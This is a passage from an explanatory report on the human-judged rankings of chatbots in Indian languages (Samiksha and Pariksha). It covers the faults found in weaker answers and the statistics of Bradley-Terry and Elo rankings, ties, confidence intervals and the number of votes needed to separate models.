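The models differed most in Assamese, where the gap between the best and worst standalone scores was 0.73. Assamese has the least available text of the 11 languages, so some developers may have trained on very little of it, which would produce a wide gap. Aya scored lowest, but its developers claim support for only two of the 11 languages, English and Hindi. Much of its poor overall result probably comes from answering in languages it wasn't meant to handle.

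Kannada had the smallest gap, 0.17. Bhat and colleagues call this surprising and say the data needs another look. The models may be equally good in Kannada, or the raters may have given similar scores to whatever they read. In Tamil, judges chose "both bad" in 39.3% of comparisons, more than in any other language.

The average scores don't reliably show which languages the models know best. Hindi averaged 2.65 and Indian English 2.61, but it would be surprising if the models were better at Hindi than at English. Different people judged different questions in each language, and the Hindi speakers may have been more generous. OpenAI's warning about IndQA, whose questions also differ between languages, applies here too. Bhat and colleagues also report that Assamese had the highest Elo scores overall, but Elo scores are relative, so they are even less useful for comparing languages.

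Comparing subjects is safer, because the same themes guided the questions in every language. Education and finance averaged 2.65, law 2.62 and healthcare 2.58. Healthcare also had the most "both bad" verdicts. These differences are small, and the order of the models changed little between subjects. Qwen3-235B-Instruct led the standalone ratings and Gemma led the comparisons in all four subjects. GPT-5 ranked second in education and finance, third in healthcare and fourth in law.

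For someone choosing a model, the language therefore matters more than the subject. A hospital in Guwahati, where many patients speak Assamese, would learn more from a ranking for Assamese than from one for healthcare across India.

### What was wrong with the weaker answers

Bhat and colleagues studied 4,749 cases from five of the models, each with ratings from two people, to find out why some answers scored badly. The most distinctive problem was in Bengali, a language of both India and Bangladesh. When someone asked whether it was safe to pay an electricity bill online, the answer recommended the Bangladeshi payment services bKash, Nagad and Rocket instead of Indian ones such as PhonePe. Another answer applied Bangladeshi labour law to a question about paid leave for training.

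The models had no information about where the person lived, and more people speak Bengali in Bangladesh than in India, so Bangladesh was a reasonable guess, though useless to the person asking. A company can fairly easily avoid this problem by telling the model which country its users are in. The researchers deliberately did not, so their test is closer to opening a general chatbot for the first time than to using an Indian bank's app.

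A Kannada speaker asked what their village health centre offered and whether it performed surgery. No model could have known this, but the model wrote about "our village" health centre and listed facilities that such centres usually have. Bhat and colleagues suggest that it should have asked where the person lived. However, each model could reply only once, so replying with a question might have lost marks for being incomplete.

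Other answers were correct but too general. When asked how insurance helps farmers after drought or the death of livestock, a model listed the benefits of insurance but didn't mention government schemes, who qualifies or how to claim. But judges liked the answer given to a Marathi speaker who wanted to buy a house. It covered the relevant laws and documents, warned about fraud and unclear ownership, and included details for the state of Maharashtra.

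Some of the language problems came from English. A Gujarati answer translated "stepping stone" word for word, which sounded unnatural. A Tamil answer about marriage law mixed English legal terms with Tamil, used two scripts and moved between casual and formal language. A Malayalam speaker asked what a breastfeeding mother should eat and whether she needed medicine to produce more milk. The reply named two drugs, listed their side effects and warned against taking them without a prescription. The judges found this part too technical, though a doctor might well have considered it the most important.

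### What experts noticed

After the main study, Bhat and colleagues held online workshops on healthcare, education and finance with 11 experts from six civil-society organisations. The experts rated a small set of answers and then discussed them. They produced far too few ratings to rank models, but they identified problems that an ordinary judge could easily miss.

The healthcare experts objected to answers that told someone with urgent symptoms to see a doctor and also suggested yoga or home remedies. They worried that people afraid of a diagnosis would try the remedy first and delay getting care, though most readers would probably find such an answer thorough. The experts also wanted chatbots to avoid giving doses.

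In the finance workshop, experts said many answers assume the user understands financial terms and can use a bank. The people they work with, especially women in villages and small towns, often borrow informally and may lack the necessary documents. The experts wanted a chatbot to ask how much money someone needs and why before it gives advice. An education expert from Nagaland, a state in the north-east, said the models kept recommending courses in digital technology, while many young people there hope to move to a big city and train in beauty and spa work.

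The Collective Intelligence Project says this stage checked a representative sample and confirmed that the paid judges and the experts agreed about quality. The full report supports a weaker claim, because it describes a discussion of a few selected answers, gives no rate of agreement and includes no workshop on law. Most of the answers were also in English, so the experts could say little about the quality of the Assamese or Tamil. We still don't know how often the paid judges preferred an answer that a doctor or lawyer would have rejected.

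### Why the two studies can't form one ranking

Samiksha's design differs from Pariksha's in nearly every respect, so the two are not editions of the same ranking, although Watts and colleagues had planned to repeat Pariksha every few months with new models.

| | Pariksha | Samiksha |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10, including Odia | 11, including Assamese and Indian English |
| Prompts per language | 20 | about 2,160 |
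| Models judged by people | 30 | 14 |
| Pairs compared | every pair on every prompt | a sample |
| Ties | one option | "both good" or "both bad" |
| Standalone rating | language, task and made-up facts | content, language, trust and local context |

Most of these changes made sense. Comparing all 91 pairs of the 14 models on all 23,785 questions would have taken more than two million comparisons. Samiksha's human judges covered about 54,000, or 2.5% of them, with two people judging each one. Judging only a sample let the researchers include many more of the problems that people bring to a chatbot.

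The pilot also led to changes in the standalone ratings. When Hamna and colleagues asked pilot judges how relevant and complete an answer was, most answers got the highest mark, so the full study asked judges to look for particular faults. The pilot judges also found it slow and difficult to record an explanation for every score, so the full study kept the recordings only for the question about local context. Both changes probably improved the ratings, but they also mean that a score from one study has no equivalent in the other.

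The main obstacle to comparing Pariksha's scores with Samiksha's is that the two studies have no model in common. GPT-4o led most of Pariksha's rankings against competitors that were often very weak, while Samiksha removed the worst models before judging began. A model that scored 1,400 in Pariksha could therefore be better or worse than one with the same score in Samiksha.

OpenAI's models ranked first in most languages in 2024 and last in Samiksha's standalone ratings, but this doesn't show that they got worse at Indian languages. GPT-5 may well write better Marathi than GPT-4o did and still rank lower because its competitors improved faster. Samiksha could have tested this by having the same judges compare GPT-4o's answers with GPT-5's.

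## How do votes become a ranking?

The simplest ranking lists models by the share of comparisons they win. This works in a study like Pariksha, where every model was compared with every other model on the same prompts. On an open site it can mislead, because some models are compared with stronger opponents than others, and a win over GPT-4o should count for more than a win over a small model from 2023. Most organisers therefore estimate the strength of all the models at once.

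### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual method is nearly a century old. According to Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each model a single score. If A's score is *a* and B's is *b*, the chance that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

where *e* is about 2.718. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one unit gives 73%. In Elo points, the same formula is

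1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, 200 points means 76% and 400 points means 91%. One unit on the first scale equals about 174 Elo points. The global site also adds 1,000 to every score, which Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call "purely cosmetic", because it doesn't change any prediction.

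To find the scores, a program looks for the set that would have made the actual votes most probable. If *p* is the predicted chance that the first model in a pair wins, the probability of that pair's results is proportional to

*p*^(wins) × (1 − *p*)^(losses)

The product of these probabilities over all pairs is the likelihood, and the program adjusts the scores to make it as large as possible. Each model's predicted number of wins then equals its actual number, which makes the answer easy to check.

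### Three models and 180 votes

Suppose three models have 60 votes per pair and no ties. A beats B 36–24, B beats C 36–24, and A beats C 42–18, so A has 78 wins, B has 60 and C has 42. If we set the average score to zero, the best-fitting scores are about +72 for A, 0 for B and −72 for C. With these scores, A's expected wins are 36.2 out of 60 against B and 41.8 out of 60 against C, which add up to its actual total of 78.

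A leads B by 72 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 74, or −2 to 147. Because that interval includes zero, 180 votes are not enough to show that A ranks above B, even though A won three-fifths of their comparisons. They are enough to show that A ranks above C, which it leads by 145 points, plus or minus 76.

The votes involving C also help to compare A with B. With only the 60 direct votes, the estimated lead would be 70 points, plus or minus 90. A's and B's results against C provide a second, indirect estimate, and combining the two estimates narrows the interval. A site can therefore rank models that have rarely been compared directly, as long as they have been compared with some of the same models.

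### What the method assumes

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each model has one fixed strength. This is reasonable for a model that people can download, but a company can change a model on its own servers without telling anyone. In December 2023, LMSYS stopped combining votes for two versions of GPT-4, and the March version scored 1,201 while the June version scored 1,152. With that gap, the March version would win about 57% of comparisons between the two. Users may have preferred it, but the gap might also have arisen because the site's visitors changed or because LMSYS had removed the March version before many newer competitors arrived. LMSYS brought it back, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

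A model's strength can also depend on the question. A model that is excellent at explaining insurance but poor at writing Marathi letters still gets a single score, somewhere in between, and a different mix of questions would change that score.

The method also assumes that votes are independent. Fifty votes from one person who dislikes long answers are weaker evidence than fifty votes from fifty people, but the standard calculation treats them the same, so its intervals are too narrow.

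Finally, the method cannot represent cycles. As Ameli and colleagues describe, it assumes that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Suppose instead that A beats B 36–24, B beats C 36–24, and C beats A 36–24. Each model has 60 wins, so all three get the same score and the method predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although the winner of each pair actually won 60% of the time. Cycles like this can arise when groups of voters want different things. Someone choosing between A and B would then do better to look at their direct results.

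Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS point out that when these assumptions fail, the method still finds the best-fitting scores, and that a standard correction gives valid intervals in large samples even if the formula for win rates is wrong. But the correction doesn't help with votes that depend on one another. If no set of scores fits well, the best fit depends on which pairs people judged most often, which is another reason for the site to reweight its votes.

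### Why the order of votes matters in Elo

The original Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, uses the same formula for win rates but calculates scores differently. It updates two players' scores after every game. If A had an expected result of *E* and an actual result of *S* (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), A's new score is

old score + *K* × (*S* − *E*)

and B loses whatever A gains. *K* sets how far one result can move a score. With *K* at 32, a common choice, a win between equals moves each player by 16 points.

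Suppose models A and B start with equal Elo ratings, and A wins six of ten comparisons. With a K-factor of 32, A finishes about 6 points behind B if its wins come first, but about 90 points ahead if its losses come first. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of 70 points in both cases because it fits all ten votes at once.

This is useful in chess because players improve and decline, and recent games are better evidence of their current strength. It also lets a club update two players' scores without having everyone else's results. Chatbot Arena needed neither advantage. LMSYS explained when it changed method in December 2023 that the site had every vote in one place and most of its models did not change. Its scores varied considerably under the original system, and the organisers struggled to find a *K* that kept them stable but let new models rise quickly.

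LMSYS first dealt with the effect of vote order by shuffling the votes 1,000 times, calculating Elo scores for each order and combining the results. The scores were steady, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they included variation from the order of the votes. When LMSYS switched to the Bradley-Terry model, the average scores were very similar and the rankings almost the same. The main improvement was in the confidence intervals, which were now clearly wider for new models with few votes than for other models.

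Watts and colleagues still call Pariksha's scores "Elo", although they calculated them by maximum likelihood so that the order of comparisons would not matter. Bhat and colleagues also report Elo scores for Samiksha, but they don't say whether they used the online update or the Bradley-Terry model.

### Does the choice of method change the ranking?

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared four ranking methods on two sets of human judgements. One had 244,978 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with fewer than 1,000 for some models and more than 30,000 for others. The other came from a controlled study of 11 models, with 2,858 comparisons spread almost evenly among them.

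Besides Elo and Bradley-Terry, they tried Glicko, a version of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each score is and adjusts uncertain scores more. They also tried a Markov chain, which can be pictured as a crowd of people moving from model to model, usually towards the winner of a randomly chosen comparison. The more people end up at a model, the higher it ranks.

The researchers took every set of three models in which most people preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and checked whether the ranking kept that order. They also set aside a quarter of the data, predicted how many comparisons each model would win, and scored the predictions from 0 to 1.

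| Method | Order kept, Chatbot Arena | Order kept, controlled study | Prediction score, Chatbot Arena | Prediction score, controlled study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo, although it predicted well, because it was very sensitive to *K* and could stay unstable after more than 1,000 shuffles. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small studies and Glicko for large, uneven collections of votes, where Bradley-Terry can overrate a new model that has won most of its few comparisons.

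They attribute Bradley-Terry's weaker predictions to its overestimating GPT-4 Turbo, which had won about three-quarters of its comparisons. This explanation is not entirely convincing. Bradley-Terry reproduces each model's total wins in the data it is fitted to, so it shouldn't be far off for a random quarter of the same data. The way they counted ties may have made a difference.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about Elo's predictions in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They took three sets of votes from the global site and predicted each vote from the ones before it. Elo was the least accurate of their four methods, typically by 3.6 percentage points. However, they used an online form of Bradley-Terry, which updates scores in the same way as Elo, so Bradley-Terry's advantage may have come mostly from smaller updates. Neither study settles which method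 predicts best.

For a study like Pariksha, the choice of ranking method hardly matters, because when every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley-Terry puts models in the same order as their total wins. In Daynauth's controlled study, where the numbers of comparisons were nearly equal, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.98. On the uneven Chatbot Arena data, that correlation fell to 0.91, and the correlation between Bradley-Terry and the Markov chain was 0.81. An Indian voting site with many Hindi votes on old models and few on new ones would therefore have to choose its method more carefully.

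### What to do with ties

The basic Bradley-Terry formula allows only wins and losses, but between 30% and 40% of the votes that Tang and colleagues studied were ties. The site usually counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

Counting ties as half-wins makes the gaps between models smaller. Suppose A beats B 36–24, with 20 ties. If we ignore the ties, A wins 60% of the remaining votes and leads by 70 points. If we count them as half-wins, A's share falls to 57.5% and its lead to 53 points. A ranking with many ties will therefore look closer than one in which organisers told judges to avoid them, as Watts and colleagues did.

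Ameli and colleagues tested two older methods that predict ties directly. The Rao-Kupper method assumes that people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold, which would give A a lead of about 56 points here. The Davidson method adds a separate term for ties and doesn't change the ratio of wins to losses, so for this one pair it would give 70 points again. Both methods have a single setting for how common ties are, and on Chatbot Arena data their predictions of ties were off by more than 10%. The researchers' own method gives each model a separate setting for its tendency to tie, and it cut the error roughly a hundredfold. Some of that improvement is expected because a method with more adjustable numbers can fit almost any data better.

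The older methods also assume that ties are most common between equally good models. Tang and colleagues found hardly any sign of this. Even when two models' ratings were very far apart, ties were only 4–11% less likely than usual. The question mattered more. Ties were 37% more likely for very easy questions and 35% more likely for highly factual ones. If two models both know the capital of Assam, their tie on that question is little evidence of which is better at anything else. When the researchers stopped updating scores after ties, predictions improved by an average of 0.5–3%, depending on the method. This small gain suggests that treating ties as evidence of equal strength does slightly more harm than good.

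In Samiksha, 23.8% of verdicts were "both bad". Counting such a verdict as half a win for each model would bring their scores closer together, even though the judge found neither answer acceptable. Bhat and colleagues don't say how they counted "both bad" verdicts, so readers can't tell from the published scores how much those verdicts affected the gaps between models.

Pariksha's majority rule, by contrast, widens the gaps between models. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of preferring A to B, which corresponds to a 70-point lead. If three judges vote independently and the majority decides, A wins 64.8% of comparisons and its lead grows to 106 points, even though the judges' preferences haven't changed. A 100-point lead in Pariksha therefore probably reflects a weaker preference among individual judges than a 100-point lead on a site that counts every vote separately.

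### From scores to ranks

The bootstrap is a common way to measure the uncertainty of the scores. In the three-model example, a program would draw 180 votes at random from the original 180, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some votes would appear several times and others not at all. It would then recalculate the scores and repeat the process, perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. A would come out ahead of B in about 97% of the repetitions, so the evidence favours A but narrowly misses the usual standard of 97.5%.

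The bootstrap takes a lot of computing when there are millions of votes. In July 2025, the global site replaced it with a formula that gives almost the same confidence intervals, according to Arena. At the same time, the site improved the reweighting that compensates for models with few votes, which widened the intervals and left more models tied.

Since November 2025, LMArena has published two kinds of rank. The raw rank simply puts the scores in order. The rank spread shows how high or low a model could plausibly be:

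- Its best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own.
- Its worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

Here is how this works for the three models, with scores measured from their average:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +72 | +29 to +116 | 1 | 1–2 |
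| B | 0 | −42 to +42 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | −72 | −116 to −29 | 3 | 2–3 |

The site used to show only each model's best possible rank, which would have put both A and B first and C second. This favored new models, because a model with few votes has a wide interval and could therefore get a high rank. The site now also shows each model's worst possible rank.

LMArena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule counts too many pairs as tied. A and C both have 2 in their spreads, so they would count as tied, even though A beat C 42–18 and their intervals don't overlap. Comparing two models' separate intervals also requires a larger lead to tell them apart than calculating an interval for the gap between them. In this example, a lead of 80 points would be enough to separate A from B using the interval for the gap, but not using their separate intervals. The interval for the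 gap is therefore better for choosing between two particular models.

Real rankings have the same problem near the top. The example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking software, uses votes released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, with 1,124 points and an interval of 1,118 to 1,131. An earlier preview of the same model was second with 1,098, but its interval ran from 1,082 to 1,114. Four models below it had intervals reaching above 1,082, so it could have been as low as sixth.

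### Why scores in different languages can't be compared

Only differences between scores have meaning, as Ameli and colleagues explain. Adding 500 points to every model's score leaves the gaps unchanged, so the predicted win rates and the likelihood stay the same. Organisers therefore have to choose a zero point, for example by setting the average score to zero or fixing one model's score.

This choice is harmless within a single ranking. But each language has its own ranking, and nobody compares an Assamese answer with a Gujarati one, so the votes contain no information about how the Assamese and Gujarati scales relate to each other.

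Samiksha's average Elo scores were highest in Assamese and lowest in Gujarati. The averages would have been equal if Bhat and colleagues had set them to the same number in every language. They would also have been equal under the online Elo update if all the models started with the same score, because one model gains exactly what the other loses. The differences must therefore come from another way of setting the scale's zero point, most likely fixing one model's score.

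Suppose that model was Aya-expanse-32B, with 1,000 points in every language. If two other models led it by 50 and 100 points in Hindi, the three would average 1,050. If they led it by 300 and 350 points in Assamese, the three would average about 1,217. Assamese would look like the models' best language only because Aya did so badly in it. This is only one possibility, but it fits Aya's last place in the Assamese standalone ratings and Bhat and colleagues' conclusion that many models did poorly in Assamese.

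The same objection applies to the finding that education had the highest Elo scores and healthcare the lowest. The standalone ratings also show this pattern, but the Elo averages add no further evidence for it.

Watts and colleagues also compare human judges with an AI judge. They report that Pariksha's Elo scores were generally lower when people did the judging, and suggest that this is because the AI judge chose fewer ties. That could be right if they fixed the score of a weak model, since more ties would then pull the other models' scores down towards it. In that case, the lower scores wouldn't mean that people thought less of the answers.

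It is safer to compare the order of the models in two languages, or the gap between the same two models in each language. Even gaps depend partly on the judges. If A would win 70% of comparisons when every judge chooses carefully, its lead should be 147 points. But if a third of the judges choose at random, A will win only about 63%, and its lead will shrink to 95 points. Careless judging in one language can therefore make the gaps between models in that language look smaller than they are.

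To compare quality across languages, organisers could include answers by skilled native speakers as an extra competitor in each language. The models' scores would then show how far they fall short of a good human answer in Assamese or Gujarati, provided the writers in each language were about equally good.

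## How many judgements does it take to separate models?

In the three-model example, 180 votes were not enough to show that A was better than B, although A had won 60% of their comparisons. The number needed depends mainly on the true gap between the models, but also on how often the organisers are willing to announce a difference that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

### Two models

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of announcing a winner when two models are equally good. The chance of detecting a real difference is called power, and a common target is 80%.

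Suppose *n* people vote and nobody chooses a tie. If the models are equally good, A's share of the votes will be around 50%, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the random error) of 0.5/√*n*. A share more than 1.96 standard deviations away from 50% turns up by chance only 5% of the time, so this is the threshold for announcing a winner. To pass it 80% of the time, A's true win rate has to be another 0.84 standard deviations further out. If δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, then

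δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√*n*

and therefore

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)²/(4δ²) ≈ 1.96/δ²

(The number 1.96 appears again by coincidence.) *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the same formula but uses 90% power, which takes about a third more votes than 80% power.

A 50-point lead means a win rate of 57.1%, so δ is 0.0715 and *n* is about 384. With that many votes, A should win by about 219 to 165, and the organisers could announce a winner if A got at least 212. Because δ is squared, halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed. It takes about 100 votes to detect a 100-point gap, 380 for 50 points, 2,400 for 20 points and 9,500 for 10 points.

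Stopping at half the recommended votes would cut the study's power to about 50%, so it would miss the difference about half the time. With only 100 votes and a true gap of 50 points, the power is about 30%. Model A would also need to win about 60 of the 100 votes to pass the threshold, which would suggest a lead of at least 70 points. A study this small would therefore exaggerate the gap whenever it detected it.

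Lee also warns against treating an inconclusive result as proof that two models are equally good. If model A gets 52 of 100 votes, its true win rate could easily be 45% or 60%.

### How close are real models?

Lee looked at 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 clear verdicts each. In a typical pair, the better model won about 82% of the time, and 26 votes would be enough to detect that difference with 90% power. But in six pairs, the better model won 60% or less. The median win rate for those six was about 57%, close to our 50-point gap, and detecting it would take 506 votes. On BigCodeArena, where people can run both models' programs before voting, 27 of 66 pairs were this close.

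The gaps that people care about most are often smaller still. In the July 2025 votes from the global site, the top model led the second by 26 points. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 1,400 votes between the two.

The win rates Bhat and colleagues published for Gemma and Aya, the best and worst models in Samiksha's comparisons, give a rough estimate of the gaps between models in Indian languages. If ties were equally common for both models, Gemma won about 72% of its comparisons that weren't ties and Aya about 37%, which puts them roughly 250 points apart. With 14 models in that range, neighbours are about 20 points apart on average.

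Lee suggests starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the gap. In his example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, and the required number of votes under the formula is 731. But after 50 votes, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. At 70% the study would need only about 66 votes, and at 50% no number of votes would separate the models. A pilot can show that a gap is very large, but it can't measure a small one. Organisers would be safer choosing the smallest gap that would matter to their readers and planning for that.

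### Many models at once

With more than two models, votes on other pairs also help separate any given two, as in the three-model example. Suppose there are *N* models of similar strength and every pair gets *m* votes. The calculation is easiest in the natural units of the Bradley-Terry model, where one unit is about 174 Elo points.

The *m* direct votes between A and B give an estimate of their gap with a variance (the square of its standard error) of 4/*m*. A third model, C, gives an indirect estimate: A's lead over C minus B's lead over C. Each of those leads has a variance of 4/*m*, so the indirect estimate has a variance of 8/*m* and is worth half as much as the direct one. There are *N* − 2 such indirect estimates. To combine independent estimates, we add up their precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance:

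*m*/4 + (*N* − 2) × *m*/8 = *mN*/8

The variance of the gap is therefore 8/(*mN*). *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2021) proves a more general result that also covers rankings in which many pairs of models were never compared directly. When the models are of similar strength and every pair has been compared, its formula gives almost the same variance.

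As before, the gap has to be 2.80 standard errors to give 80% power. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so for a gap of *d* Elo points the total is

total votes = 4(*N* − 1) × (487/*d*)²

where 487 is 2.80 × 174.

| True gap (Elo points) | Win rate of the better model | Votes for 2 models | Total votes for 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 95 | 1,300 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | 5,300 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 | 33,000 |
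| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 | 133,000 |

(For two models 100 points apart, this formula gives 95 votes instead of 100 because it treats every comparison as nearly even. At smaller gaps the two formulas agree closely.)

In the three-model example, where A led by 70 points, the formula gives about 380 votes in total, roughly twice the 180 we had.

For 15 models and a 50-point gap, 5,300 votes come to about 50 per pair. Testing each of the 105 pairs separately would take 380 votes per pair, or about 40,000 votes. Most of the evidence about any two models therefore comes from their results against the other 13. This saving depends on the Bradley-Terry model being right. If A tends to beat B but does worse than B against everyone else, the indirect votes will wrongly favour B.

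The formula also underestimates how many judgements are needed when models are far apart, because one-sided comparisons provide little information. *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2021) gives an example with four players whose strengths are 201, 200, 199 and 0. The first two players' results against the third help show whether the first is better than the second. Their games against the fourth don't help, because both win every time.

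If 15 models were spaced 50 points apart, the best would be 700 points ahead of the worst. Separating neighbours in the middle would then take about 40% more votes than the table gives, and separating the top two would take about twice the table's figure. A site can avoid some of these extra votes by choosing which pairs to compare as results come in. In tests reported in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026), choosing both pairs and prompts this way produced a full ranking with about 7–22% of the total evaluation budget.

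### Undecided votes

So far we have assumed that every vote picks a winner. In Samiksha, 24.4% of the verdicts were "both good" or "both bad", so it took about 1.32 comparisons to get one clear verdict. The estimate of 5,300 votes for 15 models therefore rises to about 7,000, and to at least 8,700 in Tamil, where judges chose "both bad" most often.

Counting ties as half-wins doesn't avoid the need for extra votes, because the smaller gap between models cancels out the benefit of less variable votes. Lee calculates a larger increase for one group of close pairs, which needs 186 votes when ties are left out and 300 when they count as half-wins. Part of that increase seems to come from treating ties as if they varied as much as wins and losses.

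Lee also found that ties made up 21% of votes in a typical close pair, compared with 11% overall. Tang and colleagues, using much more data, found a far weaker link between ties and closeness. If Lee is right, ties are most common in close pairs, where organisers most need clear verdicts, so organisers can expect to lose more of those votes to ties than the average tie rate suggests.

### Making many claims at once

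Ranking 15 models means claiming that the first is better than the second, the second is better than the third, and so on, for 14 claims in all. If each claim has a 5% chance of being a false alarm, the ranking could easily contain one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of claims. This leaves about 0.36% for each claim and raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.91. Keeping 80% power for each gap then takes (2.91 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)², or about 1.8 times as many votes.

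This protects the ranking from false claims, but with 80% power for each of the 14 gaps, the study should confirm only about 11 of them. For an 80% chance of confirming all 14, the organisers would need about 3.3 times the original number of votes, or 17,600 for gaps of 50 points.

Ranking the models correctly takes far fewer votes than showing that each model is better than the next. If neighbouring models are all at least 50 points apart, about 3,200 votes give an 80% chance that the scores will put all 15 in the right order. But the organisers wouldn't know whether the order was right, because many of the confidence intervals would still overlap.

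LMSYS used a different correction on Chatbot Arena. It calculated a joint confidence region for all the scores and took the ranks from that, so that the chance of placing any model below its true rank would be at most 5%.

### A separate ranking for each language

To rank models in each of 11 languages, the organisers need a separate set of votes for each language, or about 58,000 votes in total at a 50-point gap, before any corrections. Ranking them on each of four subjects in every language, which Samiksha's design supports, would mean 44 rankings and 233,000 votes.

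| Rankings of 15 models, 50-point gap | Votes | With 24.4% undecided | Also corrected for 14 claims per ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all languages | 5,300 | 7,000 | 12,600 |
| One for each of 11 languages | 58,000 | 77,000 | 139,000 |
| One for each subject in each language | 233,000 | 309,000 | 555,000 |

Even the last column allows a 5% chance of a false claim in each ranking. To keep that chance at 5% across all 11 languages together, the organisers would have to correct for 154 claims, which would raise the correction factor from 1.8 to about 2.5.

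At Pariksha's rate of Rs 10 per judgement, judges would be paid Rs 770,000 for the 77,000 votes covering 11 languages, and about Rs 3.1 million for the 309,000 votes covering every subject and language. An open site that collected 1,000 votes a day, spread evenly, would need 77 days to reach the first total and about 309 days to reach the second.

The same formula gives the smallest gap an existing study could detect. Samiksha's 54,000 comparisons come to about 4,900 per language. For 14 models, that is almost exactly enough to detect a 50-point gap if every comparison produces a clear verdict. If a quarter are undecided, the smallest detectable gap is about 58 points within a language, 115 points within one subject in one language, and 17 points with all the languages combined.

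These figures are approximate, because five of the models received more comparisons than the rest and a second judge on each comparison adds some information. Neighbouring models in Samiksha are only about 20 points apart on average, so the study had a reasonable chance of separating typical neighbours in an all-India ranking, but not in Kannada. Gemma comes first overall and GPT-5 comes first in Kannada, but chance could plausibly explain this difference unless GPT-5's lead in Kannada is large.

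The global site had the same problem in its first year. If its roughly 240,000 votes had been spread evenly across 50 models, it could have detected a gap as small as about 14 points. A language with 2% of those votes would have had about 4,800, enough to detect only gaps of about 100 points or more.

Organisers might want to check whether model rankings differ between languages before paying for separate ones. Showing that A's lead over B is 50 points larger in Tamil than in Hindi means subtracting one uncertain lead from another, which doubles the variance. With 15 models, this takes about 10,600 clear votes in each language, compared with 5,300 for a single 50-point lead. A study can therefore have enough votes to rank the models in each language but too few to show that the rankings differ.

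### What the ranking is for

The number of votes needed depends heavily on what the ranking is for. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs one good model, while a researcher studying how models improve might need exact scores. Suppose 15 models fall into three groups of five, with at least 100 points between groups. The leader is 50 points ahead of the second model, and the closest neighbours within a group are 20 points apart.

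| Goal | What sets the cost | Clear votes, before other corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the models into the three groups | 100 points between groups | 1,300 |
| Find the best model | 50 points between first and second | 5,300 |
| Put all 15 in order | 20 points between the closest neighbours | 33,000 |
| Measure the gap between any two to within 10 points | the precision chosen | 65,000 |

Sorting models into tiers takes few votes here because the order within each tier doesn't matter. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) shows that only the models on either side of a border need different scores. However, its method fixes the size of each tier in advance. If an organiser promises a "top five" and the fifth and sixth models are 10 points apart, sorting them could take more than 100,000 votes. Drawing the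 borders at the large gaps would be better, although organisers who do this after seeing the votes need fresh votes to check that the gaps are real.

The number of votes needed to find the best model depends on its lead over the second. If that lead is only 5 points, proving it would take more than half a million votes, but the hospital has little reason to care, since users would prefer the leader only 50.7% of the time. It is more useful to look for a model no more than, say, 50 points behind the best. The number of votes needed then doesn't rise as the leading models get closer together.

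The number of votes needed to rank every model depends on the smallest gap between neighbours, where a gap is the difference between two models' chances of beating a random opponent. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that finding the top *k* models depends on the gap between number *k* and number *k* + 1, while a full order requires every neighbouring gap to be large enough. For *n* models, the number of votes grows in proportion to *n* log *n* divided by the square of the relevant gap. The log *n* factor arises because a longer list has more places where the ranking could be wrong.

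Their result is a good guide to how the number of votes needed grows, but it doesn't give a usable number. The gap at which their method is guaranteed to work is 56 times the gap at which no method can be reliable. Because the number of votes needed depends on the square of the gap, the estimates differ by a factor of about 3,100.

Chen and colleagues studied how many pairs of models a ranking puts in the wrong order. When votes are scarce, collecting four times as many only halves the number of errors. Once there are enough votes to tell most neighbouring models apart, the number of errors falls exponentially with further votes. An organiser who publishes too early may therefore be close to the point where a modest number of extra votes would correct most of the ranking.

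No number of votes makes the scores exact. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many votes, so reducing it from 10 points to 5 raises the number needed from 65,000 to 260,000. The order of the models can settle while their scores are still uncertain, as *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) found for Indian text-to-speech systems.

### Why these figures are minimums

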